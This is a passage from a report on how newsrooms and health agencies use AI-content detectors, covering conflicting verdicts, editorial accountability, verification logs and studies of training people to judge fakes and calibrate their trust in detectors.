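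If two detectors really do disagree, it matters which one flagged the item. Suppose a cautious detector catches 60% of fakes and flags 1% of genuine items, while a sensitive one catches 90% and flags 20%. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated, which is rarely entirely true. The table starts from a 50% chance that the item is fake.

| Cautious detector | Sensitive detector | Chance that the item is fake |
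|---|---|---|
| "Fake" | "Real" | 88% |
| "Real" | "Fake" | 65% |

Averaging the two scores would hide this difference. But few newsrooms know their tools' error rates well enough to do the calculation, so they should usually look for other evidence when the scores disagree. If they can't find any, they can hold the item or report that they couldn't verify it.

They should also decide in advance which detectors to use. A journalist who keeps trying new ones until one confirms her suspicion will probably find one that does. If five unrelated detectors each flag 10% of genuine videos, there is a 41% chance that at least one will flag a given genuine video.

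### Who answers for a wrong call

*FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, divides editorial authority into three parts: the right to decide what to publish, recognition as a legitimate source of knowledge, and responsibility for the result. It argues that journalists can hand over authority to AI gradually, without an explicit policy. Editors could come to rely on a detector's verdict in this way when deciding what to publish, while remaining responsible for any mistakes.

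Fact-checkers resist leaving the final judgement to a detector. Fengler (2026), in *Fact-checking*, reports on research that drew on interviews and on the guidelines of 18 fact-checking organisations. Both emphasised human responsibility, and the interviewees considered tools for detecting AI-generated content unreliable. A Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that everyone on his team must agree before an article appears, partly to reduce bias. David Corney, a data scientist at Full Fact, told Larraz and colleagues that software can indicate whether a claim is true or false but that most claims need a nuanced explanation from a person.

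Accountability is a better reason than accuracy to leave the decision to a person. A person can explain the decision, answer a complaint and correct the article, but won't necessarily decide more accurately, since people often reject good advice. The person also needs the time and authority to overrule the detector, so an editor who has 30 seconds to clear a warning isn't really accountable for the decision.

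The outlet should answer to its readers and to anyone it wrongly accuses, even if the error came from the detector. The vendor should answer to the outlet for misleading accuracy claims and unannounced changes to the detector.

A log makes mistakes easier to trace. ATC's *Newsroom verification checklist* (2025), from a software company, includes documenting the workflow, tagging the item's verification status, keeping an audit trail and completing an editorial review. For a detector, a useful entry would include the original file, the tool's version, the date, the result, what the journalist believed beforehand, and who made the decision and why. The version matters because an update can change the result, as Google's did for five politicians' pictures. Staff should log "real" verdicts as well as "fake" ones, or they will have no record of the fakes that the detector missed.

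Logs can also endanger sources. Schellmann and colleagues warn that publishing a full provenance record could reveal where an anonymous source or a reporter was. A leaked internal log could do the same, so newsrooms should keep sources' identities and locations out of the general log.

### Too slow for a small newsroom?

Many newsrooms can't follow a routine like this for every item. Larraz and colleagues report that one in three fact-checking organisations has fewer than five employees. BBC Verify, by comparison, has about 60 reporters. Dierickx and Lindén (2023), in *Journalism and Fact-Checking Technologies*, interviewed fact-checkers at four Nordic organisations with three to ten staff each, and at Belgian media outlets. A Belgian fact-checker said they had no time to try every tool, and a Finnish fact-checker said they had few automatic tools because they lacked resources.

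One way to save time is to start with quick checks and use a detector only on items that earlier checks haven't settled. Suppose a newsroom gets 20 suspect items a week. Checking the source and looking for earlier copies takes ten minutes per item and settles 12 of them. Checking the place and time of the other eight takes half an hour each and settles five. Checking the provenance record and running the detector takes 20 minutes for each of the last three. The total is a little over eight hours, compared with 20 hours for doing every check on every item.

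These figures are invented. Eight hours is still a lot for a staff of four, but a small outlet can save more time by ignoring suspect videos that don't matter to its readers, or by waiting for a news agency to check them. It could also ask a partner newsroom for a second person to settle disagreements.

Schellmann and colleagues recommend sharing more of the work through joint verification services, modelled on the way wire services once pooled reporting, and clearinghouses that continually test tools. They also urge large newsrooms to publish their methods step by step so that smaller ones can learn from them. Such sharing is still underdeveloped, but they see promising models in groups such as Bellingcat and GIJN.

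Small newsrooms may find automatic warnings especially attractive because these take little staff time, but such newsrooms have the fewest people to question a warning when it is wrong.

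## Do training and feedback improve users' judgement?

Short lessons can make people better at spotting fakes. A course might also teach when a particular detector tends to be wrong, or how to check an item without a detector, for example by tracing a picture to its source.

Knowing a detector's weak points directly helps users decide how far to rely on it, because they can give less weight to its verdicts on items it tends to get wrong. Learning to spot fakes or trace pictures helps indirectly. Someone who can spot fakes can compare her own opinion with the detector's, though both may be wrong for the same reason. Someone who can trace a picture can settle a disagreement with the detector and find out whether it was right. Most experiments so far have taught lay people to spot fakes.

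### Learning to spot fakes

In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or to none. Everyone then judged 15 images, ten of them AI-generated.

| Lesson | Fakes caught | Genuine images called fake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 16% |
| Written tips on common flaws | 69% | 17% |
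| The same tips with example images | 74% | 20% |
| A game of finding the flaws | 66% | 19% |
| Ten practice images with the right answers | 60% | 16% |
| An explanation of how image generators work | 64% | 16% |

Only the two sets of tips significantly improved detection of fakes. Two weeks later, when participants judged new images, none of the trained groups did significantly better than the untrained one. The group that had seen example images caught 68% of fakes, compared with 64% in the untrained group. Almost a third of the participants had dropped out by then, so the experiment could have missed a small lasting benefit.

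Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) report longer-lasting gains in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*. They tested 524 people on faces from one of five image generators, before and after a lesson with practice questions. When 342 of them returned five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly, but this test reused the images from the end of the first session. The experiment also had no untrained comparison group. Accuracy was similar on a set of new images, but those may have been easier or harder than the reused ones.

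About half the participants had a general lesson, and the rest had one about the generator whose faces they would be judging. The specific lessons often worked better. On single images made with GPT-5, accuracy rose from 82% to 94% after the specific lesson, but only from 75% to 76% after the general one. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the general lesson reduced accuracy from 88% to 81%, because people called more real photographs fake. Picture editors usually don't know which generator might have made an image, so they can't choose the right specific lesson in advance.

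Lessons about visible flaws also go out of date. GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide* describes an experienced fact-checker who declared an AI-generated image authentic because it showed a perfect five-fingered hand. The guide warns that journalists who learned the signs of AI generation common in 2023 may have false confidence, which it describes as more dangerous than honest uncertainty.

People may not learn to spot false news just by working with an AI that can. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people spent a month judging news headlines with pictures, discussing them with a chatbot, and then judging new ones alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% while they were using it, but by week 4 their unaided accuracy was 15.3% lower than at the start. Each unaided test had only four new items, so the size of the decline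 is uncertain. The researchers had also removed every item the chatbot got wrong, so participants had no reason to practise doubting it.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

People who catch more fakes after a lesson may just have become more willing to call things fake. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) found that fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation could all make people more sceptical of accurate information, based on experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions* (2021), a randomised trial in Pakistan, found that some respondents became likely to label both true and false news as fake. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* reports that a short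 lesson raised overall accuracy by 3.69 percentage points but made people worse at recognising real faces.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the ability to tell fake from real from the general tendency to answer "fake". Let H be the share of fakes that a person calls fake, and F the share of genuine items that she calls fake. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

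where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). A higher d′ means that she is better at telling the two apart. A lower c means that she is readier to answer "fake". The table uses invented results for two courses.

| | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
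| After course A | 75% | 34% | 1.09 | −0.13 |
| After course B | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 0.08 |

Both courses raise the share of fakes caught to 75%, but course A does so only by making people more suspicious. A test in which two-thirds of the items are fake would hide this, because accuracy after course A would rise from 67% to 72%. In a newsroom where 5% of items are fake, accuracy would fall from 79% to 66%.

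In the average results from Geissler and colleagues, the lesson that gave tips with example images raised d′ from about 1.28 to 1.49, meaning that people got better at telling fake images from real ones. It also lowered c from 0.35 to 0.09, meaning that they became more suspicious. If only 5% of the images had been fake, the untrained group would have been right 83% of the time and the trained group 80%. The researchers conclude that their lessons didn't make people more sceptical of real images, but their statistical test was inconclusive. For the lesson with example images, the results are compatible with anything from a one-point improvement at recognising real images to a nine-point decline.

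Extra suspicion also changes how people respond to a detector. A journalist who thinks that one picture in five is fake, when the true share is one in twenty, starts from odds of 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 19. A "fake" verdict from the example detector used earlier multiplies the odds by nine, so she ends up 69% sure that the picture is fake when she should be 32% sure.

Training doesn't always make people more sceptical of true and false information alike. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, this scepticism may partly come from test design, such as the use of more false items than true ones. The statement also cites a meta-analysis in which "inoculation", teaching people to recognise manipulation before they meet it, improved their ability to tell true from false.

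The measured effect of Bad News, an online inoculation game, can depend on the mix of true and false items in the test. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* cites an experiment in which the game made people rate true items as more reliable when half the items were true, but not when most were false. *Re-examining the bad news game*, which tested the game on Indian headlines, found no significant overall change in people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones or in their general tendency to believe or doubt headlines. A newsroom that tests its own course should therefore use mostly genuine items, as in its daily work, and report how often participants accept false items and how often they reject genuine ones.

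### Learning where a tool fails

Teaching people when to doubt an AI has had mixed results. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), crowdworkers practised on examples chosen to reveal where an AI made mistakes. About half correctly identified the problem area and performed better as a result.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) used software to find patterns in an AI's errors and describe them in words for users. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) report in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that this improved people's accuracy in classifying images with an AI's help, but not in answering text questions with a language model.

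Stringham and colleagues thought the text experiment might have measured the wrong thing, because people can know that an AI is likely to be wrong and still use its answer when they have nothing better. They asked 20 people, all doctoral students or their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. After a lesson on the AI's strengths and weaknesses, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating its errors. But the participants saw the same questions both times, and there was no control group that went without the lesson.

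The lesson also made people worse at anticipating errors on some subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. Similarly, a journalist who has learned that a detector is unreliable on "poor-quality video" could wrongly apply that warning to footage that is merely dark.

Two measures help decide which of a detector's weaknesses are worth teaching to users. Coverage is the share of the detector's errors that fit a pattern, and the error ratio is the number of wrong results divided by the number of right ones among the cases that fit it. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a lesson about background music would have covered about a third of the audio errors, while a lesson about text laid over pictures would have covered only about 5% of the image errors.

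The error ratio, of wrong verdicts to correct ones, matters because users may overreact to a warning. Suppose a detector is wrong on 30 of 100 clips with music. Users who ignored all 100 verdicts would avoid 30 mistakes but lose 70 correct answers. It would be better to teach them to look for a version without music or to check those clips in another way.

Evidence on teaching people to check by other means is even thinner. Of the two school trials described earlier, one had no control group and the other found no significant benefit after three months. Neither tested whether the lessons helped anyone catch a detector's mistakes.

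### Finding out the truth

Users can't learn how reliable a detector is if they never find out which verdicts were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, in which 420 psychology students answered reasoning questions and then got a chatbot's advice on five of them. For each student, the chatbot argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was very confident about. The table shows how many of the students who discussed the questions with the chatbot switched to its wrong answer on the fifth.

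| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Students told the right answer each time | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference. Other students saw only a one-line answer with no argument, which is closer to a detector's verdict. Far fewer of them switched, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% of them followed the chatbot that had always been right and 6% followed the one that had always been wrong, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback.

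Feedback also had a drawback, because students who had seen the chatbot get every earlier answer right were the most likely to accept its final wrong answer. Their trust was reasonable given its record, but they had learned how often it was right without learning when it would fail. To learn when a detector fails, users need the right answers for many items of different kinds.

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students who had just watched the chatbot make four errors in a row still accepted its answer to a fifth question, one they felt unsure about, 61% of the time. People may keep following a tool they know is poor when they have no good answer of their own.

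Feedback on people's own judgements has had modest effects. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, showed 110 people 40 videos, told them after each whether it was fake, and then had them judge the same 40 again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on one set of videos and from 60% to 68% on another. Participants missed fewer fakes but wrongly flagged just as many genuine videos. Because they had already been told every answer, the gains may reflect memory more than skill. Geissler and colleagues found that practising on ten images with feedback made no difference to how well people judged new ones, perhaps because "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't tell people what to look for.

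### When the first few verdicts are wrong

People often lose trust in an AI when they see it fail. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who got feedback on a chatbot that was always wrong followed it in 56% of disagreements on the first question and 35% on the fourth. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) measured how much people would pay to use an AI after seeing its mistakes. They bid an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy tasks did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones.

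Both experiments varied the number of errors, so they can't show whether an early error does more damage than a late one. In practice it probably does, because a user who gives up on a detector after a bad start sees no more of its verdicts and can't discover that it is better than she thought. If her first impression is too favourable, however, she goes on using the detector and may eventually notice its mistakes.

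A detector's first few verdicts are poor evidence of its accuracy, whether they turn out right or wrong. A detector that is right 90% of the time has a 41% chance of making at least one mistake in its first five verdicts, and one that is right only 70% of the time has a 17% chance of getting all five right.

### Why experience at work can mislead

Feedback at work is rarely as clear as in these experiments. Jones and colleagues point out that it may arrive too late to learn from, reflect many causes besides the AI's advice, or never arrive at all. An editor may see a correction months later, when she has forgotten what the detector showed. A health agency that answers a rumour and then sees it fade can't easily tell whether the rumour was growing in the first place.

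Feedback can also be selective, which may be worse than none. Suppose a newsroom uses the example detector on 1,000 items, 5% of them fake, drops everything it flags, and publishes the rest. If readers report every published fake, the newsroom will learn that 855 of its 860 published items were genuine, so the detector will appear to be right 99.4% of the time. The staff won't learn that 95 of the 140 items they dropped were also genuine.

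Users can find errors that nobody complains about by picking some verdicts at random, both "fake" and "real", and checking them without a detector. This takes time, but even a few checks a week would find some of these errors. Users should record the items they can't settle separately, because leaving them out may make the detector look better than it is on difficult material.

What users learn about an AI tool may no longer be true after an update. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem that a language model got wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only one for the newer GPT-4o. Someone who had learned the older model's weaknesses would have doubted the newer one too often. Detectors can change just as quickly, as Google's did in October 2026. After an update, a team should treat its old results as weaker evidence and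 retest some of the same files.

### A scorecard for one detector

A team can keep a record of how a detector performs on items confirmed as fake or genuine by other means. The team should count results for fake and genuine items separately.

Suppose the team has tested 100 genuine items and the detector flagged none of them. The false-positive rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

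p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of items, though it is too high for very small samples.

| Genuine items tested, none flagged | 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A detector that flags none of 100 genuine items in a test could still have a false-positive rate of 3%. At that rate, in a newsroom where 5% of items are fake, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes would be wrong in about 39% of its "fake" verdicts. In NewsGuard's test of war photographs, Hive and Sightengine flagged none of 15 authentic pictures, which on its own is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 18%.

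One mistake doesn't make a tool useless either. A single false positive in 100 items raises the upper limit only from 3% to 4.7%.

These limits apply only if the tested items resemble those the team will check later. Results from a hundred photographs straight from staff cameras are poor evidence of how the detector will perform on screenshots sent through a messaging app. The team could keep a separate tally for each type of item, but dividing 100 items equally among four types leaves only 25 of each. Even if none produces a false positive, the upper limit for each type is about 11%.

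The scorecard becomes more useful if staff also record what they thought before seeing the detector's verdict and what they decided afterwards. The team can then use Schemmer and colleagues' two measures to see how well staff tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. A detector's accuracy may stay the same while its users get better or worse at using it.

### Courses for journalists and health workers

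Trainees' opinions of a course are a poor guide to whether it works. In the study by Guo and colleagues, 89.9% of participants said the training had improved their ability to identify fake faces, although the general lesson made some groups less accurate. In the experiment by Geissler and colleagues, the practice group reported the highest average confidence but caught the fewest fakes.

Few journalists seem to get any AI training. *Artificial Intelligence Training in Media* (Sarrionandia, Peña-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 14.1% of 504 media professionals in the Basque Country had received any AI training in 2024, and only 8.5% had received it from their employer. The figure was 25.8% in digital media but 5.8% in television. These figures cover AI in general, so the share who have learned about detectors is probably lower.

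Training materials can also teach bad habits. The GIJN guide suits newsroom deadlines because it sorts its checks into 30-second checks, five-minute checks and deeper investigations. But in one exercise, it tells journalists to research an image further if a tool gives a forgery probability of 70% or more. A journalist who applied that rule everywhere might ignore a score of 60% on a picture she already had good reason to doubt. In the test of difficult images described earlier, Hive scored most of the fakes below 50%.

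Simulations let journalists practise the whole decision. Sohrawardi has extended the role-playing exercises described earlier into a training platform with AI-generated scenarios. A small pilot in 2025 found the platform workable and promising for teaching, but in need of refinement. The pilot was designed to assess feasibility, usability and educational potential, so it does not show that the training improves journalists' decisions at work.

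A larger trial could test that by randomly assigning journalists to the simulation or to ordinary training. Some weeks later, both groups would handle new stories with a detector that was sometimes wrong. The researchers could then compare how often each group followed correct verdicts, rejected wrong ones and published fakes.

Since 2020, the World Health Organization has run courses for health workers who manage rumours. These staff mostly judge trends, so a test of their training should measure different decisions. Trainers could show them a dashboard on which a rumour appears to be growing only because the vaccine has been in the news. They could then check whether trainees read a sample of the posts before recommending a response, and whether they still acted promptly when the rise was real.
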